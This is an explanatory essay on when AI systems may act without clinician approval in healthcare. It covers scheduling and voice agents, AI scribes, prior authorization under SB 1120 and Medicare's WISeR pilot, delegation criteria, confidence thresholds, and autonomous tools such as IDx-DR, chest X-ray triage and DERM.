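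Sierra, which makes AI agents, claims that one of them doubled mammogram bookings, and Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) names completed screenings as the next measure. Booking screening mammograms suits automation fairly well, because the women have no symptoms and a week's wait rarely matters. But a woman who tells the agent she has found a lump needs a diagnostic examination soon. If the agent booked her a routine screening in three months, that would still count as a successful booking, so counting bookings would not reveal the mistake.

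### Calls with patients

An AI voice tool at UC San Diego phones patients before a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach. UC San Diego Health says the tool uses data from the patient's record to explain the preparation, medicines and logistics. Staff can review the outcome of each call, and nurses phone patients who need more specific advice. The hospital reports that no-shows and late cancellations fell within weeks in a small pilot, but gives no figures.

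Healthmonix, a healthcare analytics company, reports figures from the hospital's presentation at a conference in May 2026. The tool had completed more than 4,000 calls since December 2025, and the no-show rate had fallen from 10–15% to about 6%. Before launch, the hospital ran more than 500 test calls, and nurses led attempts to make the tool fail.

Healthmonix mentions no control group, and the hospital also describes daily meetings and rapid improvements during the work, which could have contributed to the result. Penn Medicine reports that even automated calls without AI conversation reduced missed appointments among high-risk patients when added to its text reminders. In its survey of 186 patients who had missed an appointment, the most common reason, given by 22%, was that they did not know they had one. A conversation may well work better than a recorded menu, but another hospital should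 want a controlled comparison before it plans around a 6% no-show rate. According to the AMA's *How AI clears the way for colonoscopy screening*, Atlantic Health has set up such a comparison, in which about half of its scheduled colonoscopy patients received AI calls and the rest received the standard outreach.

Many patients contacted by an AI agent don't complete the conversation. At WellSpan Health, an agent contacted 1,627 patients who had opted in to coaching before a colonoscopy, and 30.8% completed the conversation, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026). Someone has to follow up with the other 1,100 or so, or at least find out which ones still need help.

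Advice about medicines carries most of the risk in these calls. Patients who take blood thinners or insulin may need to change their doses before a colonoscopy, and a wrong instruction could cause bleeding, a clot or dangerously low blood sugar. One hospital's AI caller for heart procedures leaves all medication questions to nurses. It seems reasonable to let software read out instructions that a clinician has written for that patient, but working out a new instruction during the call is much closer to prescribing.

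Incoming calls are harder because the patient chooses the subject. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that, in the pilot, the agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. This could free nurses for the sickest callers. But a patient on chemotherapy who calls about a prescription and mentions a fever may need treatment within hours. The fall in direct calls doesn't measure how long such patients waited for a nurse, and that delay is the figure to check before expanding the service.

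### Records

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for a clinician to sign. Suppose a patient says lisinopril made her lips swell, a reaction that could block her airway if it happened again. The scribe writes that she takes lisinopril and tolerates it well. Her doctor, signing twelve notes at the end of the day, misses the error. The next clinician copies the medication history into a new note, and a specialist copies it from there. A year later, renewal software searches the record, finds three notes listing the drug as tolerated, and renews the prescription.

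Two of the three notes are copies of the first, so the three provide no more evidence than the first alone. If the doctor later corrects the original, the copies will still contain the error.

The chief executive of a healthcare AI start-up warned Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that putting AI-written patient histories straight into permanent records, with no human oversight, would lead to "terrible mistakes" at a large enough scale. Another participant considered omissions as important as invented facts, since a medication entry without its milligram amount is immediately dangerous. Omissions are probably harder for a tired doctor to catch, because there is no wrong sentence to notice.

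Even a low error rate produces many errors across thousands of notes. If one note in 1,000 contained a serious mistake that the doctor missed, a hospital group with 5,000 visits a day would add five such mistakes to its records daily.

Errors can also multiply when one AI system uses another's output. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical agents that rarely made things up when working alone, but did so at rates approaching 14% when linked in a chain, because early errors led later agents to invent facts. That figure is not an error rate for visit notes, and a scribe whose draft goes to a doctor is a much simpler arrangement. The finding is more relevant to a clinic that wants one system to write the record and another to act on it.

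A clinician should check the draft before it enters the permanent record, but approving a full page at once encourages skimming. The software could instead have the clinician separately confirm the entries that later decisions depend on, such as allergies, doses and new diagnoses.

### Why approving and denying carry different risks

In prior authorization, a doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay for a treatment before the patient has it. AI can compare the request and the attached records with the insurer's coverage rules, then approve the request or flag it for a person.

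If the software wrongly approves a request, the insurer pays for care that its rules exclude, but the patient gets a treatment her doctor recommended. If it wrongly denies the request, she may go without care she is entitled to, or wait in pain during an appeal. A denial also overrules a clinician who has seen the patient, and if the software denies alone, it does so without anyone else having looked at the case.

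Wrong approvals are also easier to find than wrong denials. The insurer can audit a sample of the claims it paid. It could audit denials too, but has less reason to, and without an audit a wrong denial is found only if the patient or doctor challenges it.

A rough calculation shows how different the two standards should be. Let $q$ be the probability that a request meets the coverage rules, $r$ the cost of a clinician's review, $C_A$ the cost of a wrong approval and $C_D$ the cost of a wrong denial. If the clinician would always decide correctly, software should decide alone only when its expected error costs less than the review:

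$$\text{approve alone if } (1-q)\,C_A < r, \qquad \text{deny alone if } q\,C_D < r$$

Suppose a review costs $50, a wrong approval wastes $1,000, and a wrong denial does $20,000 of harm. The software could approve a request alone if the request had more than a 95% chance of meeting the rules, but could deny it alone only if that chance were below 0.25%.

The insurer pays for wrong approvals, but most of the harm from wrong denials falls on patients. An insurer that counted only its own costs might set $C_D$ close to zero, and the formula would then allow its software to deny almost any request. This is a good reason to restrict denials by law.

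Automatic approval can also let through an unnecessary knee operation that injures the patient, and a doctor's recommendation is little protection if the doctor is committing fraud. The cost of a wrong approval also varies widely between services. Medicare's average spending per service on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to an analysis by the health research organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. If a wrong approval would waste $21,200 and a review still costs $50, the software would need to estimate about a 99.8% chance that the treatment is justified before approving it alone. Insurers should therefore decide separately for each service whether software may approve it without review.

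California's SB 1120, one of several state laws on the subject, restricts denials by AI but does not prohibit automatic approvals. Since 1 January 2025, health plans and insurers covered by the law may not let AI "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about groups.

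The ban on delay could matter as much as the ban on denial. If software approves most requests in seconds and sends the rest to a doctor, the patients whose requests go to the doctor wait longer than the others because of how the software sorted them. Objecting to this would be strange if every request used to wait for a doctor. But if the doctor's queue takes three weeks, the software has in effect denied those patients care for three weeks.

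### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has required prior authorization for only a short list of services. On 1 January 2026, it added 13 more in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year pilot. The added services include skin substitutes, epidural steroid injections for pain, and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired six technology companies to review the requests with AI. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) explains that doctors may skip the request but then face a review before Medicare pays the claim.

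The terms treat approval and denial differently, as SB 1120 does. CMS (2025) said that licensed clinicians, "not machines", would make any final decision that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules. CMS also said that the model excludes emergency services and services whose delay would pose a substantial risk to patients. Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

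These terms did not prevent long delays. The University of Washington's medical system reported that urgent approvals used to take one day and standard ones three, but that both took 15 to 20 days under WISeR, according to Senator Cantwell's office. If urgent requests took as long as routine ones, it seems nobody was effectively sorting them by urgency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the program, found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, compared with CMS's target of 72 hours.

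The records also show that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, told CMS it would approve every request until its system was fully functional. This was a sensible plan, because Medicare would pay for any mistakes. Yet in March, Ohio providers were still complaining of long waits, and one had cases that had waited more than a month and a half. CMS could reduce the risk of such delays by treating any request as approved if the vendor has not answered within 72 hours.

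Two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix in Washington state, denied more than it approved. High denial rates don't prove that the denials were wrong, since CMS chose services it suspected were wasteful. But Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent letters to four of the six vendors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

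The vendors have a financial reason to deny requests because they can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. CMS pays them nothing for a denial that a provider or patient overturns on appeal, and may take back money already paid. Poor scores for timeliness and accuracy reduce payment rates by only 5–10%, according to EFF. A wrong denial that nobody appeals could therefore earn the vendor nearly as much as a correct one.

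Use of the services has fallen. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a research letter in JAMA that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Relative to the other states, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other WISeR services by 19.5% in the first six months. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also measures the effect of the whole program, and requiring doctors to ask permission would probably reduce use even if people handled every request.

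WISeR was still running in November 2026, despite several attempts to stop it. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the model to Congress before launching it. A House committee voted in June to block the model's funding, but the measure had not become law by the end of that month. In July, the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end the model, according to Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

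CMS also planned to start exempting doctors with good records in July, beginning in Washington. To qualify, a doctor needs approval for 90% of at least 10 requests, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). The exemption is a good idea because it spares reliable doctors and leaves reviewers more time for doubtful requests. But in early data from Texas, only 62% of requests were approved on the first try, and Virtix, which handles Washington, had denied more requests than it approved. If Virtix's denials were often wrong, careful doctors would fail to qualify.

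A planning document from June 2025 discusses possibly adding more urgent services later, including air ambulances and cancer treatment. If CMS added them, the model would lose one of its best safeguards, the exclusion of care that is dangerous to delay.

### The case for automation and the physicians' objections

Insurers that run private Medicare plans argue that AI helps with clinical decisions and reduces administrative work, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Automatic approval supports this argument best. If software approves a straightforward request while the patient is still in the consulting room, she can book her treatment that day and human reviewers have one fewer case to read. Careful review can also spare patients procedures that would not help them. If the insurer checks before treatment, the doctor is less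 likely to learn from an audit months later that the insurer won't pay.

Software can't deliver this speed if the request arrives by fax. US insurers must switch on electronic connections for prior authorization by 1 January 2027, but few are ready (Heath, 2026, *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*). Most are struggling to connect their IT systems and adapt their workflows, problems that better AI would do little to solve.

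Before WISeR launched, the American College of Physicians warned that it could have unintended consequences and called for reform based on transparency and evidence-based care, according to ACP's *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025). Transparency matters because each vendor runs its own proprietary algorithm, as Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports, so similar requests might get different decisions in Texas and Ohio. A doctor who doesn't know why a request failed will also struggle to correct it.

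Critics also doubt that a clinician's review is enough, because busy reviewers tend to defer to the software, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Even software that only approves requests can influence denials, because a reviewer who knows that the AI has already approved the easy ones starts out suspicious of every request left in the queue.

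The physicians' complaint about delay has the best support so far. There is much less evidence on the AI's accuracy, and WISeR's troubles may have been caused as much by a rushed launch and the vendors' pay as by any algorithm. Those troubles are still a reason to doubt the claim that mistakes in prior authorization do little harm.

### When an administrative action is clinical

An administrative action is clinical if it affects whether or when a patient gets care. Sending a bill is purely administrative, but refusing to book a patient until she pays is a clinical action. Closing a referral after three unanswered calls is also clinical, although the software may record it as routine list maintenance. Kelly gives the example of a patient with diabetes who is having a heart attack but sends a message that sounds minor. An AI agent that marks the message as routine has made a triage decision.

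Taken literally, the test also covers appointment reminders, because a reminder can change whether the patient turns up, but few people would want a nurse to approve every one. As with insurance requests, it matters whether the action helps the patient get care or holds it back. Software can usually offer an earlier slot or pass a caller to a nurse by itself, while a decision to delay or refuse care needs a clinician.

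Moving people towards care has drawbacks, though. Giving one patient an earlier slot makes it unavailable to others, and an agent that passes every caller to a nurse saves no time. Clinicians therefore have to authorise some delays in advance. For example, they might let the software book routine screening mammograms up to six weeks ahead, provided that it first asks about symptoms and sends anyone who reports a lump to a nurse that day.

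## The patient: which cases an AI may handle alone

Scheduling software might book routine mammograms itself but send anyone who reports a lump to a nurse. Nearly every system that acts without approval for each case depends on sorting patients this way. Sorting can make even a mediocre AI safe, because if the AI handles only the easier half of cases and passes on the rest, its errors on the harder half never take effect.

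Before the AI works on a case, inclusion and exclusion criteria determine whether it may handle the patient. After the AI answers, the system can still withhold the answer if the AI's confidence is low or the answer conflicts with something else in the record.

### What makes a patient suitable

Stability is whether a condition is changing, and severity is how ill the patient is. A man with serious heart failure may have taken the same doses for two years, while a woman with slightly raised blood pressure may have started her first tablet last week. Software can predict his response to another month of treatment better than hers, but a mistake with him would do more harm. A clinic might let the software renew her tablets after a few months of steady readings but keep a doctor in charge of his indefinitely.

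A minimum age usually reflects where the evidence stops, because developers test on adults first. A maximum age, such as 75 for lisinopril renewals, is a crude proxy for frailty and failing kidneys, since it excludes a fit woman of 76 but accepts a frail man of 74. The rule should also use a recent kidney test if the record has one.

Renewing a lisinopril prescription can harm a fetus, but pregnancy matters even when the AI's action carries no such risk. IDx-DR, an AI system that screens for diabetic eye disease, only reads photographs. But the disease can progress very rapidly in pregnancy, according to a 2018 FDA statement that R&D World reproduced. A correct reading may therefore reveal little about the state of a pregnant woman's eyes three months later.

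A patient's other illnesses and drugs are risky mainly in combination. Lisinopril raises potassium a little, but a patient who also takes potassium tablets can reach a dangerous level. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and any trial will have few or no patients with most of them. Developers therefore tend to exclude whole groups of patients, as UpDoc does with type 1 diabetes, or limit the AI to a list of permitted drugs, as Utah's prescribing pilots do.

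Software should never treat a missing test as a normal one. A patient may have no recent kidney test because she is healthy, or because she has been too ill to travel to the clinic. An out-of-date result is harder to catch because the field in the record is filled in. Each item needs its own time limit, perhaps a year for a potassium test in a stable patient and a few days for an answer about whether she is pregnant.

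Finally, the patient has to resemble the people the developer tested the system on. A stable, healthy 30-year-old with a complete record is still a poor candidate if nobody in the test was under 50.

### Delegation criteria

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia and colleagues propose "delegation criteria" that assign each case to one of three pathways. In the first, the AI's prediction is the final decision. In the second, a clinician decides without a prediction from the AI. In the third, a clinician sees the AI's prediction and the reasons for it before deciding.

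Earlier designs sorted cases mainly by the AI's confidence. One of them, for breast cancer screening, improved sensitivity (the share of diseased patients a test finds) by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists. Jia and colleagues object that confidence alone ignores what the answer means for the patient. An AI that is 99% sure of a cancer should still pass the case to a doctor. They list six factors:

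| Factor | Question for the designers |
|---|---|
| Type of task | Can we define the input, the output and the patient group exactly? |
| Clinical context | Does anything in the patient's history or symptoms matter that the AI cannot use? |
| Criticality | How much would each possible output affect the patient's care? |
| AI confidence | Has a validation study shown that the score tracks accuracy? |
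| AI failure modes | On which cases within its scope does the AI often err? |
| Human failure modes | Where do clinicians often err, so that the AI could support them? |

Designers consider the type of task first, because some tasks are unsuitable for delegation however carefully the other criteria are set. Reading images and laboratory slides is more suitable than managing patients in intensive care, whose condition can change in minutes. Designers then weigh the other five factors together.

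The paper's example is COBIx, an AI tool that examines slides of tissue from the large bowel. It sorts them into normal and four abnormal categories, which separate tumours and their precursors from other disease, and urgent from non-urgent cases. A biopsy would pass through these steps:

1. The system checks that the slide is a colon or rectal biopsy from an adult, prepared with the standard stain.
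2. A quality check rejects slides that are blurred or folded, contain too little tissue, or include tissue from elsewhere, such as the small bowel. These go to a pathologist.
3. If the patient has had a transplant and might have graft-versus-host disease, in which donor cells attack the body, the slide goes to a pathologist. The disease is so rare that COBIx has not learned to detect it.
4. COBIx marks out the glands and cells, measures their features and classifies the slide. Even a small area of cancer or high-grade precancerous change makes the whole slide abnormal.
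5. If its confidence is low, a pathologist reads the slide and may ask for the AI's prediction. If it is confident that the slide is abnormal, a pathologist reads it with the AI's support, and urgent cases come first.
6. If it is confident that the slide is normal, the system looks at the endoscopy report. When the endoscopist also saw a normal bowel, the AI may issue the report alone. When the endoscopist saw something abnormal, a pathologist must review the slide.

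The last step is the best part of the design, because the endoscopist's view comes from a different source and can reveal an error that the AI made with full confidence. But if COBIx missed microscopic colitis, a common cause of chronic diarrhoea, the endoscopy report usually wouldn't reveal the error, because the bowel tends to look normal through the endoscope and only the biopsy shows the disease.

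The proposal includes no results from running the whole procedure on patients, and the likely savings are modest. Large bowel biopsies make up about 10% of a laboratory's requests, and 30–40% of these biopsies are normal. Even if the AI reported every normal one alone, the laboratory's caseload would fall by only 3–4%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that normal slides are probably the quickest to read, so the workload would fall by less than the caseload. They also worry that trainees who rarely see a normal slide may start finding disease where there is none.

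### Acting only above a threshold

Step 5 needs a number that separates confident answers from doubtful ones. Suppose the AI attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each answer and acts only when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Let $N$ be the number of patients, $n(\tau)$ the number whose scores reach the threshold, and $w(\tau)$ the number of those for whom the AI is wrong. Two quantities describe the result:

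$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n(\tau)}{N}, \qquad \text{error among accepted cases} = \frac{w(\tau)}{n(\tau)}$$

Coverage is the share of patients the AI handles alone. Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, and if higher scores go with fewer errors, it also lowers the error rate among those patients. In an invented example, an AI assesses 1,000 patients and would be wrong about 60 if it acted on them all.

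| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the AI handles alone | 700 | 400 |
| Wrong answers among them | 14 | 2 |
| Coverage | 70% | 40% |
| Error among accepted cases | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Patients passed to a clinician | 300 | 600 |

The higher threshold prevents 12 AI mistakes, but it gives clinicians 300 more patients to assess. If clinicians made no mistakes with these patients, they would do 25 assessments for each mistake avoided. If they were wrong about 3% of them, they would make nine mistakes instead of the AI's 12, and would do 100 assessments for each mistake avoided. That may still be worthwhile when the mistake is a missed cancer, but probably not when it is an unnecessary repeat blood test.

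A threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a 90% chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated. Developers can check calibration by grouping answers with similar scores and comparing those scores with the share of answers that were right. They should also choose the threshold on one set of patients and measure the error on another, because a threshold chosen to do well on one set will tend to do worse on the next.

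### Good averages and unfamiliar patients

At the threshold of 0.98, the AI made two mistakes among 400 patients. Suppose 20 of the 400 had a kidney transplant and both mistakes were among them. The error rate is then 0.5% overall, 10% for the transplant patients and zero for everyone else. A hospital would miss this problem if it checked only the overall figure, or if it split its results only by age and sex.

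Reporting coverage and error for each group is the obvious remedy, but small groups give weak evidence. If an AI makes no mistakes on $n$ patients, the true error rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An AI that makes no mistakes on 20 transplant patients could still have an error rate of about 14%. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the developer would need about 600 such patients with no mistakes. Excluding rare groups, or requiring a clinician to review their cases, is often more practical than waiting for proof.

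Confidence scores can't be relied on to find these patients. Many classifiers compute their scores with the softmax function, which turns a raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$ into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's probabilities always add up to one across the categories it has learned, so they only compare those categories with one another and include no option for "none of these". If a classifier with COBIx's five categories were given a case of graft-versus-host disease, it would have to divide all the probability among those five, and might well assign 0.97 to "normal".

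According to research that Jia and colleagues cite, unfamiliar cases tend to get somewhat lower confidence scores than cases the AI classifies correctly, so a threshold catches some of them. But neural networks are often overconfident, and researchers have not agreed on the best way to compute confidence. COBIx's procedure therefore uses the patient's history instead of the score for the transplant question.

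### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes in the United States keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic do the screening itself. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that FDA had authorised in any field of medicine, meaning that no clinician has to interpret the photographs. Jia and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in 2025 that regulators had approved no device for autonomous use.

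*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the manufacturer-funded study behind the authorisation. The study enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and detailed retinal scans, which a specialist reading centre graded to establish the correct diagnoses.

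Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases graded on the same scale.

For a patient the software has cleared, the relevant error rate is the share of cleared patients who have the disease, which was 4.3% in the trial (25 of 581). The rate would probably be somewhat lower in an ordinary clinic, because the trial deliberately recruited extra people with high blood sugar. Most of the missed cases were less advanced. The software missed one of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

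The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, people with known severe retinopathy or swelling of the central retina, and anyone with past laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. I.M. Matters' *First AI device approved to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2018) lists much the same groups as patients who should not use the device, and adds pregnant women. Many of these patients are more likely than average to have serious disease, so they should see an eye doctor anyway.

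The software itself also excluded 33 people, whose photographs it classified as too poor to assess. Ten of them (30%) turned out to have more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of the people it could assess. A clinic that told patients with an "insufficient quality" result to try again next year would have sent all ten away.

The 73 participants without complete results were also more often Black (47%, compared with 28% of those with complete results) and more often 65 or older (48%, compared with 31%). Abràmoff and colleagues report that only the condition of the eye's lens differed significantly between the groups. But a simple test on their published counts, comparing Black participants with everyone else, gives a p-value of about 0.001. The software accounts for only part of the gap, because the 73 include 40 people whose reference grading was incomplete. Among people the software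 could assess, the trial found no significant difference in accuracy by race. Any disparity may therefore be in who gets a result, which accuracy figures do not measure.

The system is now called LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have installed it, and notes that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. Competitors have followed, including AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) tested AEYE-DS in three studies with more than 1,200 patients, again people without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

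### Normal chest X-rays

The usual proposal for chest X-ray reporting is to let AI sign off normal films and leave the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested this idea on existing X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals around Copenhagen. A commercial tool labelled each film as "high confidence normal" or not. Two chest radiologists read every film to establish the correct answers, and a third settled their disagreements.

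The tool flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The hospitals' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3%, though a radiologist may reasonably omit a finding unrelated to the reason for the X-ray, such as a worn spine in a patient with a cough. The gap was narrower for critical findings, with a sensitivity of 99.8% for the tool and 93.5% for the original reports.

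The tool cleared 130 films as normal, for a coverage of 8.5%. Ten of them were abnormal, so the error among accepted cases was 7.7%. The 99.1% sensitivity does not measure this error, because sensitivity is the share of all abnormal films that the tool catches. The tool missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal films, but it cleared so few films that the ten misses were a noticeable share of them.

The 7.7% error rate falls to 0.8%, or one in 130, if only critical findings count as errors. Nine of the ten films behind the higher figure showed trivial findings, such as an extra rib. The tenth belonged to a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). He had a very faint pneumonia that the hospital's own report also missed, and a CT scan found it five hours later.

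Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Findings that are normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease would be alarming in a healthy 20-year-old. A patient may also need further tests after a normal X-ray. Their example is a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan.

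The Danish study included only posteroanterior films, for which the patient normally stands facing the detector. Patients too ill to stand are X-rayed from a different view, often in bed, so the results do not cover them. The tool also did not use earlier X-rays, which a radiologist would check to see whether a shadow was new.

Coverage, the share of X-rays that an AI can correctly clear, depends heavily on the patients. For this tool it was 7.8% overall but 11.6% among outpatients, who are healthier. In a later study of 1,961 patients by the same group, AI could clear 24.5% to 52.7% of X-rays without significant findings, according to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray*. Across the studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a rapid review, AI could triage an average of 42.3% of all X-rays, with a range from 15.0%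 to 99.8%. A hospital's coverage could be far below that average, so it should measure coverage on its own patients before budgeting. A good method is a silent trial, in which the AI reads real cases but its answers do not affect care. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports one at five NHS sites.

ChestLink is already certified in Europe for autonomous use, and Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* describes it as signing off normal adult X-rays without a radiologist. But in the UK, the rules on medical radiation currently forbid this because a human operator must sign the report, according to Nash and colleagues.

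### Skin lesions in the NHS

The NHS uses DERM, an AI system from Skin Analytics, to assess skin lesions after a GP urgently refers a patient for suspected cancer. Trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and a fixed algorithm suggests a diagnosis. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway. A clinician may review that decision first, or DERM may make it alone.

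England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, at first wanted more research before any NHS use, according to its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024). After objections, a panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. The final guidance of May 2025 conditionally recommends DERM for three years while the NHS gathers more evidence, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. NICE last reviewed the guidance on 17 March 2026 and has since renumbered it HTG746 without changing the recommendations.

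NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that DERM, working alone in NHS services, found 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. The data cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had the final outcomes needed to calculate these figures. A smaller real-world study measured sensitivity at 94.0% for DERM and 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. That is fair, but the overlap does not show that the two are equally sensitive. DERM's interval ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so the study could not rule out that DERM misses one cancer in seven.

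The committee also considered what a clinician's review adds, and its figures allow a rough calculation. Of 1,000 urgent referrals, about 6%, or 60, are cancer. If DERM finds 95% of the cancers and correctly clears 42% of the other cases, the rate assumed in the company's economic model, it clears about 398 people. Three of them, or about 0.75%, have cancer. If a clinician reviewed those 398, sensitivity might rise to 98%, which would catch about two of the three missed cancers. But in one study, reviewers overturned 40–50% of the cases DERM had marked for discharge. At that rate, review would send 160 to 200 people back into the queue to catch those two cancers.

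DERM is for people aged 18 or over, and it cannot assess lesions under hair, under nails, on the palms or soles, or on mucous membranes such as the lips. In NHS services, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM.

DERM can assess patients with brown or black skin, but it may not discharge them alone. NICE recommends that a healthcare professional review these patients until there is more evidence. In one of the main studies no participant had black skin, and in another 1% did. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE judged the numbers too small to rely on. If the data had included ten cancers, for instance, a tool that misses a quarter of cancers could still have caught all ten by chance. *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, by the company's founder, Daly, describes the affected group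 as skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale.

### Consent and refusal

A patient who meets every clinical criterion may still not want a machine to decide. NICE states that people must give informed consent before AI is used in their care. Nash and colleagues read UK data protection law as giving patients a right to opt out of a fully automated diagnosis, and they want AI-generated reports labelled so that patients know when they can use that right.

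Many patients may well opt out. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Attitudes may soften with experience. Of 21 people interviewed about being offered a DERM assessment, most were highly satisfied, especially with its speed, though some accepted the AI only because a professional would check the result.

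Patients who refuse AI need an acceptable alternative. If a patient can have an AI result on Tuesday or see a dermatologist in four months, she may well agree to the AI because of the wait rather than because she trusts it. She should at least know both waiting times and how often each method misses a cancer, which is close to what the experts advising NICE recommended.

Suitable patients can also decline to have an AI handle their case, but consent doesn't make a patient suitable. If a man with blurred vision agrees to be screened by IDx-DR, his agreement doesn't make the software any better at assessing eyes like his.

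### The patients left out

Criteria like these tend to favour people who are fairly well, have complete records and resemble the participants in past trials. Those left out are often sicker, older, poorer or from minorities, and they keep waiting while others get an answer the same day. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports fears among 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group, that disability, language, cost or unfamiliarity with technology would shut people out of medical AI.

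Skin Analytics, which sells the product, made a similar case to NICE. According to its submission in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, one in three melanomas and squamous cell skin cancers is on a non-urgent pathway, and the resulting delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. If dermatologists are also less accurate on darker skin, as the company claims, sending patients with darker skin to a dermatologist is not obviously the safe choice.

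A patient can still benefit from an AI that may not handle their case alone. Someone with dark skin gets both DERM's assessment and a clinician's, which may well be better than either alone. Other patients get more care when the system passes them on. A diabetic patient with floaters needs an eye specialist, and a screening result would only delay the appointment. A patient whose blood test is out of date needs a new test, which the software can often book by itself.

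Clinicians should also spend the time the AI saves them on the patients it doesn't handle. NICE heard that automated use of DERM could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists on the urgent pathway. But a hospital could use the freed appointments to clear another waiting list, or cut the posts. Hospitals should track waiting times separately for patients the AI handles and patients it doesn't, and treat a growing gap as a fault in the service.

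Developers can also reduce the number of patients excluded by testing the AI on them. FDA's original authorisation of IDx-DR covered only people aged 22 and over. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that, in a later randomised trial, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study of the system's successor at eight primary care sites. The successor uses a cheaper handheld camera, which could bring screening to clinics that cannot afford the original equipment.

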